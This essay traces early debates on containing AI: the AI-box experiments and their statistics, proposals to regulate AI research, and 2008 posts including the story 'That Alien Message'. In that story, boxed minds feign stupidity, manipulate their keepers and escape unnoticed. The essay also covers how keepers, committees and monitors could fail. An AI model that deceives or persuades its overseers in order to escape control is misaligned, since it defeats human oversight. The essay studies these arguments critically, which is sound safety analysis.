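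Wiik worried that the AI player might lie, even when agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must send the public message admitting that he let the AI out. An AI player who cheats gains nothing unless the gatekeeper goes along with it, and Yudkowsky thought that getting someone to go along "shows something in itself". A gatekeeper who overlooks a broken rule has certainly been influenced, but readers who see only the result can't tell whether the AI player won within the rules.

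Yudkowsky wrote that the players were trying to resolve a disputed question, not to play a fair game. The question he had in mind was whether a person could always just refuse to let the AI out. The rules are reasonable for testing that, because a person doesn't need a gun, laboratory or committee to refuse.

### Five games

Nathan Russell let the AI out in March 2002 and gave up $10. David McFadzean, whom Yudkowsky described as better known in the community, had heard about Russell's game and thought it proved nothing. He let the AI out in July and gave up $20.

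Yudkowsky told Hal Finney on SL4 that McFadzean's game ran for about four hours, past the two-hour minimum, because the AI may keep talking for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. A fixed two-hour limit would have given McFadzean the win, but a real AI would still have been there to try again the next day.

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky disclosed three more games. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him, and he quoted an offer of $5,000. Russell and McFadzean had each passed up a small prize by letting the AI out, but these new gatekeepers would have to pay a large sum. Yudkowsky checked that his opponents could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped there, writing, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

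Yudkowsky doubted that the players in the three later games were sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI couldn't persuade them. They were curious, and he was tempted by the money. His web page limited the game to people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. Whoever won the three later games, they provide little evidence about the sceptic's claim, because they mostly tested whether Yudkowsky could persuade curious people to give up large sums.

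Russell Wallace was one of the two gatekeepers who beat Eliezer Yudkowsky. *AI-box experiment*, an entry on the hostile wiki RationalWiki, quotes his comment that he treated release as a serious question throughout but was never "on the verge of doing it". So a gatekeeper could seriously consider a skilled human persuader's case and still refuse.

### How much five games can show

Yudkowsky won three of five games, or 60%, but five games are too few to estimate his true win rate precisely. If his true rate against such players were only 15%, he would still win three or more games in about one of every forty sets of five. If it were 95%, he would win three or fewer about as rarely. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%. It also assumes that the five gatekeepers were a fair sample of some larger group, which they weren't, because they came to him and the terms changed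 partway through.

Five games are too few to show that serious money makes people immune. Both losses came in the last three games, which were played for higher stakes, but this would happen 30% of the time even if the stakes made no difference. Two losses can fall among five games in ten ways, and three of those put both losses in the last three games.

None of this weakens the claim that some resolute people can be persuaded. One success is enough to establish it, provided the gatekeeper really was resolute. Russell and McFadzean had both doubted that an AI could persuade them, and both let it out. Despite Wallace's win, their losses ought to worry anyone who relies on feeling equally certain.

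The claim that boxes fail is much broader, and it depends on how the keepers are organised as well as on how well each resists persuasion. An AI with a 15% chance of persuading any one keeper, the bottom of the range, would have about an 80% chance of getting out if it talked to ten in turn and any of them could release it. If it had a 60% chance with each keeper but had to persuade all five members of a committee, its chance would be about 8%. Both figures assume that the keepers decide independently, which makes the committee look safer than it would be if an argument that worked on one member also worked on the others, as it may well do. Nobody can learn from the games which arrangement a laboratory would use, or how well it would work.

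On his web page, Yudkowsky called the results of the AI-Box experiment "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

### Corwin's twenty-six trials

Justin Corwin reported a much larger set of games on SL4. He ran 26 trials with no time limit, according to the Alignment Forum wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)*. Corwin approached his subjects himself, whereas the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games had approached Yudkowsky. The page doesn't give Corwin's number of wins, and states only that across both men's games, he and Yudkowsky got out on "many - but not all - occasions".

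Twenty-six games could in principle give a much more precise estimate of the win rate than five. If Corwin had won exactly half, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%. But we can't calculate an interval without the number of wins, and the phrase on the wiki would fit a wide range of results.

Corwin's recruiting also changes what the trials can test. It avoids relying on people who enjoy a challenge, but it lets the AI player choose his opponents. The sceptics' claim was about people who had made up their minds, and somebody Corwin approached may never have held a firm view about boxing an AI. If such a person released him, it would show that ordinary people can be talked into things, which nobody on SL4 had denied.

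Still, a second successful AI player makes it less likely that the wins depended on something peculiar to Yudkowsky. Arenamontanus, a member of a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, made this point in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread started by Byzantine Laser. He linked to a July 2002 "sequel" on SL4 by "some other guy", very probably Corwin, and thought it reinforced the conclusion that a persuasive AI of merely human ability would be hard to keep locked up.

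### Were the gatekeepers committed?

Finney found the games fascinating and said he would never have believed the results. But on 8 July 2002 he asked how committed the gatekeepers had really been, although they had said they were firm. He also asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all.

This was the most useful objection anyone made at the time, because it concerns the one condition that even the modest claim depends on. A gatekeeper who has never thought about why the AI is in the box may have little to say when the AI asks. As a remedy, Finney suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give him reasons to hold out. Everyone could then read how determined he was. Yudkowsky called it a very interesting point, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to his web page.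 His account of the three later games doesn't mention such questioning.

RationalWiki's entry makes the objection more rudely, saying that Yudkowsky beat his own "acolytes" and lost to outsiders. It gives no evidence for this division, and "acolytes" is a poor description of Russell and McFadzean, who played because they disagreed with him about boxes. They did belong to his circle, though, and may have been more willing than a stranger to consider his arguments.

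The game is a poor test of how committed a real gatekeeper would be. A player who types his surrender knows that nothing will escape, whereas a real gatekeeper might believe that he was risking everyone on earth. But a real AI could also offer real cures, which he would want to accept. The game leaves out the strongest reasons for and against releasing the AI, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

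### The secret transcripts

On 9 July a member called Zero Powers asked whether anyone could read the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he didn't want people to read a transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. As long as "AI-boxers" didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he said, they would "have a harder time logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

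The worry was reasonable, because an argument that moves a tired person late in a long conversation may look weak to a stranger who reads it later, and the stranger will then underestimate her own chance of giving in. But some readers would be right to think they would have held out, and secrecy prevents them from learning this as effectively as it prevents others from wrongly believing it. Secrecy also makes Finney's question impossible to answer, since nobody can read the conversation to see how firm the gatekeeper was.

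Some people doubted that the games had happened. One contributor to the Eclipse Phase thread, who described himself as a scientist, pointed out that two people could have agreed to pretend, or that one person could have used two accounts. Arenamontanus replied that he knew some of those involved and found them very sincere, but admitted that this assurance depended on his own credibility. Yudkowsky's announcement of his two losses is better evidence against a hoax, because someone inventing a record of irresistible persuasion would have had little reason to include them.

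RationalWiki's complaint that such secrecy is contrary to the methods of science is harder to answer. Arenamontanus largely agreed with it. He wanted the experiment done "properly", without the secrecy and ideally in a peer-reviewed paper, with anything too sensitive cut from the transcripts. He thought nobody had done this because the people best placed to do it were already convinced and had other work. He also thought the study might matter more than they supposed, since a surprising number of AI researchers didn't realise that an AI could be tricky to control.

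### A human actor, a single keeper and a sheltered AI

Yudkowsky's wins strengthen his argument because he is less capable than a superintelligence. Finney reasonably concluded that if a man could win in a few hours, a superintelligence should be far more able to. Yudkowsky's losses are weak evidence against his argument, because a superintelligence would be a much better persuader. The experiment could therefore count against the sceptics, but no result could have shown that boxing works.

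RationalWiki's entry disputes the inference that a superintelligence could talk its way out because a human did. It argues that a wider gap in intellect can make persuasion harder, and gives the example of trying to convince a two-year-old that he doesn't want a cookie. The example has some force, because a clever argument doesn't work on someone who can't follow it. But adults who understand small children manage them without winning debates, and the claim was always that a transhuman AI would understand people very well.

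The experiment's reliance on a single gatekeeper is a more serious limitation. A colleague of Arenamontanus's had cited real prisons as a counterexample. Presumably many prisoners argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because they face a system of rules, checks and penalties for disloyal guards. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it. Another member noted that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners but never hold the keys to the cells. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a later essay, expresses doubt that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, and treats the results of the games as suspect for that reason.

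The comparison doesn't refute the games, because a guard who opens a door breaks the law and goes to prison himself, while the rules allow the gatekeeper to open it. But it does show that institutions have long known how to avoid depending on one person's resolve. Arenamontanus also saw, as Brown had in 1998, that an AI can escape through how people use its output. He proposed that one person ask the questions and another receive the answers, but did not claim that this would stop a superintelligence.

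Yudkowsky's web page also lists variants for future tests, including a panel that has to agree by majority or unanimously, and a group whose members the AI can approach in secret. In another, the AI could win by giving the keeper a Trojan horse, and a third party would judge whether the gift counted as one. He said that he didn't have time to run these tests and that anyone who wanted to try them was on their own. A laboratory would have learned more about designing a box from these variants than from any number of further games against a single keeper.

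Colin Hales, another SL4 subscriber, objected that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but noted that some people wanted to train the AI with outside exposure and box it afterwards. Hales still thought the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation", and argued that an AI raised in isolation would learn mainly the lessons of isolation and deprivation. He wanted it out of the box from the first day so that it could learn niceness by experiencing it.

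Hales disliked boxes as much as Yudkowsky did, but his objection identifies a box that the games never tested, one around an AI that knows almost nothing about people. Such an AI might struggle to manipulate anyone, though it would also be of little help with human problems. Yudkowsky also argued, in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, that a fast enough mind could work out a great deal from very little data. The developers of today's language models instead train them on a vast amount of human writing before anyone decides what they can access.

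### From experiment to link

By 2008 Yudkowsky was describing this exchange as routine. He wrote in the essay that the experiment began the "Nth time" someone asked why people couldn't just keep an AI isolated in the computer. The "standard reply" was the argument about persuasion, and after 2002 a web page accompanied it.

The page is an odd answer to give someone with a proposal. Its argument is a few lines of dialogue, and the rest is rules, links to the results and a refusal to explain them, which ends with the advice to "respect the unknown unknowns". Readers of Feynman's story of the five visitors could object to a particular step, such as accepting the brain scanner. They could not do this with the experiment's results, because there was no transcript. The rules also excluded designs with two keepers or no release procedure, so a newcomer who proposed one could not learn from the page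 whether it would work.

In the essay, Yudkowsky didn't answer each design separately because describing the specific flaws in proposals for boxes and other shortcuts "would be a whole long story in each case". He instead offered a general rule that, since building a Friendly AI looks impossible, readers should be very suspicious of any solution that seems to take only ordinary effort. The rule makes sense as a way to save his time, but it treats every box as a substitute for Friendly AI and doesn't address people who, like Wales, wanted one as an extra precaution. Regulars on LessWrong were still sending newcomers to the experiment in 2010.

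The link also started arguments on other forums. Byzantine Laser posted it to the Eclipse Phase forum because it seemed relevant to the game, and within 21 posts members had raised divided control, layers of guards and a proper published study. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, did much the same on Felicifia, a forum popular with utilitarians. He proposed a panel of gatekeepers who could talk to the AI only as a group and would all have to agree. They would hold fervently opposed views, so that no appeal to one conviction could win them all. He wanted a firm religious believer, a confirmed atheist, someone who would prefer the world to end, and a stranger picked at random. Yudkowsky was not in either thread to call the question basic, and both got further with the design of a box than the SL4 exchange of July 2002 had.

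Byzantine Laser and Arepo also both started from an incomplete record. Yudkowsky's page still lists two games, both wins for him, although someone has since updated it with the Singularity Institute's present name. Byzantine Laser reported only those two results. Arepo believed they were the only games until another member, DanielLC, told him that two gatekeepers had won, which DanielLC had read on RationalWiki.

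## Proposals to restrict AI research, 2002 to 2003

A few weeks before David McFadzean let Yudkowsky out of the box, members of the Extropians list were arguing about whether anyone should be allowed to build such an AI. On 13 June 2002 Eugen Leitl, a regular on the list, proposed measures to restrict the research. He wanted to make software vendors liable for insecure systems and to break up monopolies, which he thought would make networks more secure and leave a runaway AI fewer machines to take over. He also wanted networks to have traffic monitoring, hard partitions, sandboxes and separate shutdown circuitry. The authorities would track AI publications, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers, and dangerous work would proceed only under strict containment rules.

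"None of above guarantees anything," he added. He claimed only that the measures would lower the risk and that their drawbacks would be tolerable. To refute that, a critic has to show that the measures would lower the risk too little or that their drawbacks would be too great, not just that someone could get around one of them.

### Five days of asking how

Leitl wrote his list only after several people had pressed him for it. On 8 June he had called for fewer experiments of the most dangerous kind, in which an AI keeps improving itself, and for technologies that would make people less vulnerable. He hoped people would eventually move their minds into computers ("uploading") and could then face a runaway AI as equals. Until then, he wrote, the research needed regulation. Yudkowsky asked how long that period would last, what would end it, and how uploading could come first when it needs so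 much computing power and neuroscience. Leitl replied that he had no specific scenario and that enforcing a ban was a separate issue for later.

Yudkowsky called enforcement "the crux of the entire issue", and he was right, because a ban that only conscientious people obey could do harm. He argued that a slowdown would hold back university and nonprofit research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. This applies the slowdown argument of 1998 to a whole field. His ordering is plausible, but it matters less if careless groups depend on what careful ones publish, since slowing the careful groups would then slow everyone.

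They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Leitl said he didn't have to prove anything, because Yudkowsky was the one proposing something extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis" and said he could as easily put the burden on whoever proposed a new regulation. Each had a point, since the operator of a nuclear reactor should have to show that it is safe, and anyone proposing a law about reactors should have to say what the law would be.

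Other members doubted the idea of restricting AI research. Ames (2002) thought it impossible to curb experiments that could run on millions of computers and equated giving up AI with suicide. Hal Finney saw little evidence that AI was on a path to success, and expected other technologies to cause severe problems first.

Rafal Smigrodzki preferred Leitl's idea to Yudkowsky's but feared that Yudkowsky was right. He asked what laws Leitl's plan would need, and how many policemen and soldiers. Leitl answered by posting his list, which gave people a proposal they could examine.

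Smigrodzki answered the proposal item by item the same morning. He wrote that most AI researchers planned to work on local machines, so more secure networks would slow an AI's spread only after it was too late. He argued that tracking researchers and hardware well enough would require worldwide surveillance, which would require either political unification with China and Russia or a nuclear war with them. Without unification, he wrote, competing states would build the AI in military laboratories.

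Leitl compared his rules to those for genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens, which also needs trained experts, large facilities and specific supplies. He expected AI to be decades away and to come from evolving programs by brute force, which would take too much hardware to hide. Smigrodzki answered that some autocratic states could hide even nuclear weapons projects. He also asked why Leitl objected so forcefully to Friendly AI if he thought its builders incompetent. Leitl said that no current project was a threat, but that the ideas were dangerous because they might motivate more capable people.

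Much of this depends on how much hardware an AI needs. A government could find an enormous facility, but it would have no hope of tracking purchases if a few workstations were enough. Leitl has been right about this so far, since companies train today's most capable models in very large data centres. That doesn't answer Smigrodzki's point about rival states, because a government that can find a data centre may still want one of its own.

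### Hibbard's three choices

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book about safe AI, argued on SL4 for regulating AI. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued that corporations would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them to pursue power. He thought only a strong public movement for regulation could make them protect everyone else. He was criticizing a passage in *Creating Friendly AI* in which Yudkowsky expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky had relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

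Ben Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. In a "hard takeoff", an AI improves itself so fast that nobody has time to respond, while a "soft takeoff" leaves time for regulation and careful review. Hibbard expected a soft takeoff, and wrote on 26 May that the first intelligent machines might be decades away, with years or decades more before the singularity. He conceded that regulation would be too late if progress were much faster.

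Hibbard then described three possible policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had advocated in *Wired* in 2000. They could allow it without regulation, which Hibbard said was the position of the institute and "most members of the SL4 mailing list". Or they could allow it and regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible, because outlaws would build AI anyway, and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible, because frightened voters would demand action, and almost certain to be unsafe. That left regulation, though he did not claim it would guarantee safety.

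Hibbard's "most members" is an opponent's impression, though neither Brian Atkins nor Jeff Bone had wanted to hold AI back in 2001.

Outlaws who could defeat a ban could also defeat a regulation. Hibbard answered that regulation, unlike a ban, would have to hold only until a legal project built a safe AI, and that the legal project would have huge advantages. Outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while the United States could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Regulation would then slow the careless builders, which is the reverse of what the slowdown argument predicted. The plan depended on the legal project building a safe AI, and nobody knew how to do that.

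Hibbard wasn't asking anyone on SL4 to stop work. He thought regulation would be counterproductive until some project made a breakthrough.

### "Name one specific regulation"

Yudkowsky replied that he had been through similar conversations before. He challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that Hibbard believed would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said this challenge had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation".

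Hibbard answered on 29 May, first warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. His proposed rule covered any learning machine that could perform at least a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15. Such a machine would be allowed only one initial goal, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could get exemptions, subject to inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

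He offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project could develop non-exempt learning machines above the limit. The project would have enough funding to attract talented designers away from outlaw projects, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of its designs.

To catch everyone else, Hibbard proposed regulating chip makers, since chips are everywhere but few factories make them. The government could require every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N to contain a circuit that would detect when the chip was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and would stop it unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict sales of the most powerful chips to inspected computing centres. Police would cultivate informers, since an ambitious project employs many people,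 some of whom might take bribes or have feuds. Treaties and an international inspection agency, like the one for nuclear energy, would deal with other countries.

The less strict version would also license private projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they had complied.

Hibbard listed developments that could make the plan fail. Somebody might reach human-level AI with only 10^11 operations per second, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations and hire gifted designers. Hibbard wrote that, whatever readers thought of his rule, the only chance of a safe singularity was for a democratic government to create it under pressure from an aggressive public movement.

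The proposal is thorough for an email, specifying who must comply, what they must do, who inspects them and who settles disputes. Its limit of 10^15 operations per second is now out of date. That was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he used as an example, which ran at 4 × 10^13, but a single processor of the kind used to train today's AI models can perform about 10^15 simple operations per second. A regulator can change the limit, however, and the idea of a threshold is still in use. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation, although it counts the total operations used in training, not the speed of the machine.

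Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. In the passages that Hibbard quoted and answered, Yudkowsky criticized the goal, arguing that an AI that wanted to see signs of happiness could drug everyone or replace people with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. It would seem to work until it was powerful enough to do this. The objection is a good one, and it is more serious for a law than for one laboratory's design, because a law that imposes a single goal on every legal project gives them all the same flaw.

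Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn that happiness involves things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This doesn't answer the objection, because an AI could understand exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. By 2006 Hibbard had dropped the idea of fixing the AI's recognition of emotions in advance, and wanted the AI to keep learning from people.

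The plan for enforcement doesn't depend on the flawed goal. Chip monitoring, licences and embedded inspectors would work just as well for a rule that required a different goal, or one that kept large learning machines switched off until reviewers approved them. A limit on computing power would also target a danger Yudkowsky had described on 10 May, when he wrote that the largest computers were the most dangerous because people who didn't understand what they were doing might use them to create AI by brute force.

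Yudkowsky wrote that Congress, which would employ the inspectors, "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", but he did not discuss the inspectors themselves. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, which he wasn't, he would prohibit Hibbard's type of AI because it was "invariably fatal". This was a specific regulation that, by his own account, would improve the odds if enforced, and Hibbard had just described how one might enforce it. Hibbard objected that a ban on reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward on which his design relied, would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

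Yudkowsky had asked for a rule that its proposer believed would help, so Hibbard met the challenge as worded when he gave one. Yudkowsky showed that the rule was probably a bad one, but he did not show that nobody could name one.

### The standard of detail for Friendly AI

The challenge is useful against people who call for "regulation" without giving details. But anyone who can't draft a workable law loses the argument by default to supporters of unregulated AI, who don't have to explain in the same detail how it would turn out well.

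Yudkowsky's own plan could not have passed a test like this. Hibbard had complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. "Yes, I know," Yudkowsky answered, adding that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". He agreed it was alarming that he lacked a full specification, and said he was working on one. He could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write the same guidelines themselves.

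This is a strong argument against Hibbard's inspectors, who would have had no reliable standard to apply. Hibbard pointed out that government workers already regulate nuclear reactors, but engineers know far more about what makes a reactor safe than anybody in 2003 knew about what makes an AI safe. The argument applies equally to letting anyone go ahead. Hibbard wanted designers to prove their designs safe, and under that rule an honest inspector would have rejected every application, including the institute's.

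SL4 members were comparing regulation and Friendly AI as ways to survive the singularity, so they should have given some credit to an unfinished plan of either kind. Their double standard is partly excusable. A law compels people who disagree with it, so legislators have to settle its wording in advance, whereas researchers can begin with an incomplete theory and improve it.

In 2002 Yudkowsky told Leitl that he would choose whichever scenario was fleshed out enough for people to examine whether it would work. Friendly AI had far more text behind it, but he came to reject much of that text. In the same month as this exchange, he was already leaning away from the account of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) updated the theory and joked that the update would not become "dreadfully obsolete" for about a month. By 2006 he couldn't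 think offhand of any positive proposal in the 2001 book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result he had rederived. He stood by some of its criticisms of other methods and remarked that it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right, an observation that also applies to regulations.

Friendly AI also had an enforcement problem. In 2003 Yudkowsky said there was "not a chance" of enforcing it on someone who opposed it, so his plan needed a Friendly project to finish before any dangerous one. He gave no more detail about how to ensure this than Leitl had given about uploading. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without government.

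### How the regulars treated Hibbard

Hibbard got a long, point-by-point reply within about a day of posting his critique, while a newcomer who proposed boxing an AI might get only a link. Another member, Durant Schoon, joined in to defend the institute's guidelines, and the discussion lasted three weeks. When Yudkowsky wanted to use a 2001 paper by Hibbard as an example of a failed design, he offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal.

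Hibbard was worth arguing with because he had a peer-reviewed paper, a book and a rival theory, but these also drew the argument towards his theory. Much of the exchange is about whether intelligence depends on learning from rewards or on reasoning about probabilities, and the reply to his draft regulation focused on the goal he had chosen. Despite Hibbard's standing, Yudkowsky gave him the same challenge he had used on other people.

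Samantha Atkins scornfully called Hibbard's faith in the public "touching" and wrote that most Americans believe in demons and can't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard concluded that the institute's side had contempt for democracy and said it reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky answered Leitl at length, but also accused him of deliberately misrepresenting Friendly AI. Leitl complained that Yudkowsky kept sending people to an "unreadable" document of more than 800 kilobytes instead of answering a few direct questions on the list. Yudkowsky replied that he had answered them and that Leitl had kept writing the same things.

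Unlike most people whose proposals the regulars rejected, Hibbard kept the exchange on his own website and continued to press his point. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) credited Yudkowsky's newer theory with removing the undefined terms but complained that it still discounted politics. The list of his writings that he has kept up in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* includes a May 2023 article calling for transparency about AI on the internet. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both turned the article down.

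## Overcoming Bias on boxes and question-answering machines, 2008

On the mailing lists, Yudkowsky had to explain separately to Brian Atkins in 1998, Ken Clements in 1999 and Michael Wiik in 2002 why boxes fail. On Overcoming Bias, he could explain it once at length and link to it the next time someone asked. He published two such explanations there in 2008, a short story in May and an essay at the end of August that scripts the usual conversation with a newcomer. Readers could argue back in the comments, and at least one who did was an AI researcher.

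### Humanity in the box

In *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 notice that stars have begun to change brightness, one star per second. The changes encode a stream of bits, which stops after a month and a half, or about four million bits, and starts again ten years later. The planet's best minds work out that each batch is a picture, projected onto a flat grid, of objects in a five-dimensional space. They have to revise their theory of that space's physics after the third picture, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

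After thousands of years, humanity realises that the senders are creatures with tentacles, apparently not very bright, who are trying to teach it the word "rock". It concludes that it lives in a simulation on their computer, and it pretends to be stupid while planning how to persuade them to let it out. Most people go into frozen storage while a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. When the senders finally explain how to reply, humanity studies their psychology, talks them into giving it internet access and breaks into their computers. It then pays somebody outside to mix some vials that arrived by post, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. By then half a billion years have passed in the simulation but only three days outside, and the senders suspect nothing.

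In Yudkowsky's post, humanity stands for a boxed AI and the senders for its keepers. He wanted readers to infer that a mind much faster and cleverer than its keepers could learn about their world from very little data and escape before they noticed anything wrong. Readers follow the plan from the point of view of those trying to escape, and every step looks sensible. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than his 1998 claim that a superintelligence could control people like puppets. Ben Jones, who had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing on Friendly AI, commented that he had never seen anything as convincing as this post and the one before it.

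The story ends before humanity does anything to the senders, so it covers escape but not harm. A commenter called Unknown doubted that people in that position would want to destroy their simulators and thought they would happily cooperate. Yudkowsky still needed his separate premise about an AI's goals to argue that escape would lead to catastrophe.

### Sixty billion to one

Half a billion years pass for the prisoners in three days of their keepers' time, so the prisoners think about sixty billion times faster. The ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second outside, which means the senders are running a video at about two hundred frames a second. If a keeper leaves the room for five minutes, the prisoners have more than half a million years to plan.

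If time ran a thousand times faster inside, three days outside would be eight years inside. A clever group could plan a lot in eight years, but it could hardly work out an alien world's biochemistry and build machines from it. A later commenter called the time gap "completely unrealistic" and warned readers not to change their beliefs because of fiction. Another replied that the story was a corrective for people who assume that what they can't imagine can't happen. That seems a fair account of its use, since the story shows that a fast enough mind could outwit its keepers but leaves open whether anyone will build one that fast.

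The keepers of a simulation also control its speed relative to their own. They can slow it down, or pause it every few seconds to read what the prisoners have been telling each other. The senders do neither. Either step would reduce the benefit of having a fast thinker.

Thinking fast doesn't speed up the outside world. In Yudkowsky's story, the prisoners need only about 45 minutes of the senders' time to receive instructions for replying, win internet access and figure out the network. They spend nearly all of the remaining three days on laboratories, deliveries and self-assembling machines. A keeper who checked what was leaving the network would have had most of that time to catch them, although they were well disguised.

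### What a falling rock gives away

Yudkowsky interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

People had told Eliezer Yudkowsky that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed, and said that on average one bit of data can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. At best, then, thirty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion. But a few frames of video contain millions of bits, so the limit is much too loose to protect anyone keeping an AI in a box.

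The limit is on information and doesn't account for the work of extracting it. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method Yudkowsky described, considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives more weight to the simple ones, and requires infinite computing power. A real machine has to find the good hypotheses without trying them all. A commenter named Pearson therefore asked for a proof of concept, in which someone would show a limited program of this kind a bent blade of grass or three frames of a falling ball and see whether it produced anything like modern physics.

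Yudkowsky answered that if an AI could play this game, then either somebody had already solved Friendliness or humans were "dead flesh walking". Pearson replied that he had meant a limited program, not a full AI. He asked whether Yudkowsky also wanted people to stop experimenting with universal search algorithms, which look through all possible programs for one that solves a problem. Nobody in the thread responded to this. Pearson's experiment would have taken little effort. A weak program's failure would not have refuted a claim about superintelligence, but it might have shown how far practical methods fall short of the ideal one.

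Escaping by persuasion also requires an understanding of psychology, which is harder to infer from a video than physics is. A commenter named Nick pointed out that a falling rock looks the same whichever species films it. Another commenter, Marcello, listed what the video could reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the kind of light, and the colours the camera's makers can see. Caledonian objected that an AI would need to know about planets, minerals and optics before it could infer any of this. Marcello conceded that nobody has the computing power to try every possible set of background knowledge, though he thought intelligence could find shortcuts. Nick answered that Marcello's facts would still fit a wide range of psychologies.

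Nick had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's own statement of the limit makes an exception for bits that don't correlate with the quantity being inferred. The humans in his story could guess at the senders' minds because they had their own evolution for comparison and a whole planet's experience from before the first star flickered. An AI that had seen only a rock would have neither.

Few keepers would give an AI so little information, however. Another commenter noted that even read-only internet access would give an AI everything people have written down. The premise about learning from little data therefore matters mainly for an AI that knows almost nothing about people, like the one Colin Hales had described on SL4 in 2002.

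### Whether the prisoner knows

In the story, humanity discovers the box only because the senders signal to it by making the stars flicker, and nobody would have planned an escape without that signal.

This gives keepers only a small loophole. Talking to an AI reveals that somebody is outside, and an AI that never receives a message is Dan Fabulich's space heater. A keeper might avoid this with a program that solves mathematical problems as they arrive and never models where they come from. But the premise still holds for a mind that wonders about the source of its data, as a general intelligence presumably would.

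The keepers in Yudkowsky's scenario also don't know how clever their prisoners are, and apparently never look. In the comments, Phillip Huggan tried to imagine keepers who took precautions, such as monitored laboratories, screened mail, a cap on the number of machines in a distributed computation, and computers built to wear out before anyone could use them to create an AI. He also proposed setting neutron bombs beside shipments of protein. Patrick, another commenter, replied that none of this was safe against something that could out-think its designers, and compared blocking a single route to banning boxcutters on planes.

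Billy Brown had made the same argument in 1998, before anyone had described a box. Huggan had described several defences, and complained that he was smarter than a grizzly bear or Ebola but would probably still lose to either. He asked people to "specifically disprove" what he had written. One reader eventually did, at least partly, by arguing that nobody would pay for such precautions until a disaster showed they were necessary, and that a computer rigged to explode at the first anomaly would kill its owner over some ordinary bug. These are good objections, and they would apply however intelligent the AI was. They don't address the cap on distributed computation, which was Huggan's most practical idea and resembles Bill Hibbard's plan for monitoring chips.

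### The conversation as a script

On 30 August 2008 Yudkowsky posted *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which he wrote both sides of a conversation he said he'd had many times. "Every now and then, someone proposes the Oracle AI strategy," he began. In the conversation, a newcomer suggests an AI that only answers questions and says it wouldn't have to be Friendly because it wouldn't need any goals.

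Yudkowsky replied that a question-answering machine would need goals to decide how to think. Most arrangements of a computer's memory are not good answers to anything, he argued, so a machine that reliably produces good ones is picking out a tiny fraction of the possibilities. It has to choose which methods to try, which information to collect, and how to improve its own code. People overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything, but you used a watch you had bought, a neck you learned to turn as a baby, and a brain that evolution had shaped for such work. He allowed that people could quibble about the word "goal", but insisted that the machine would need powerful optimisation, whatever they called it.

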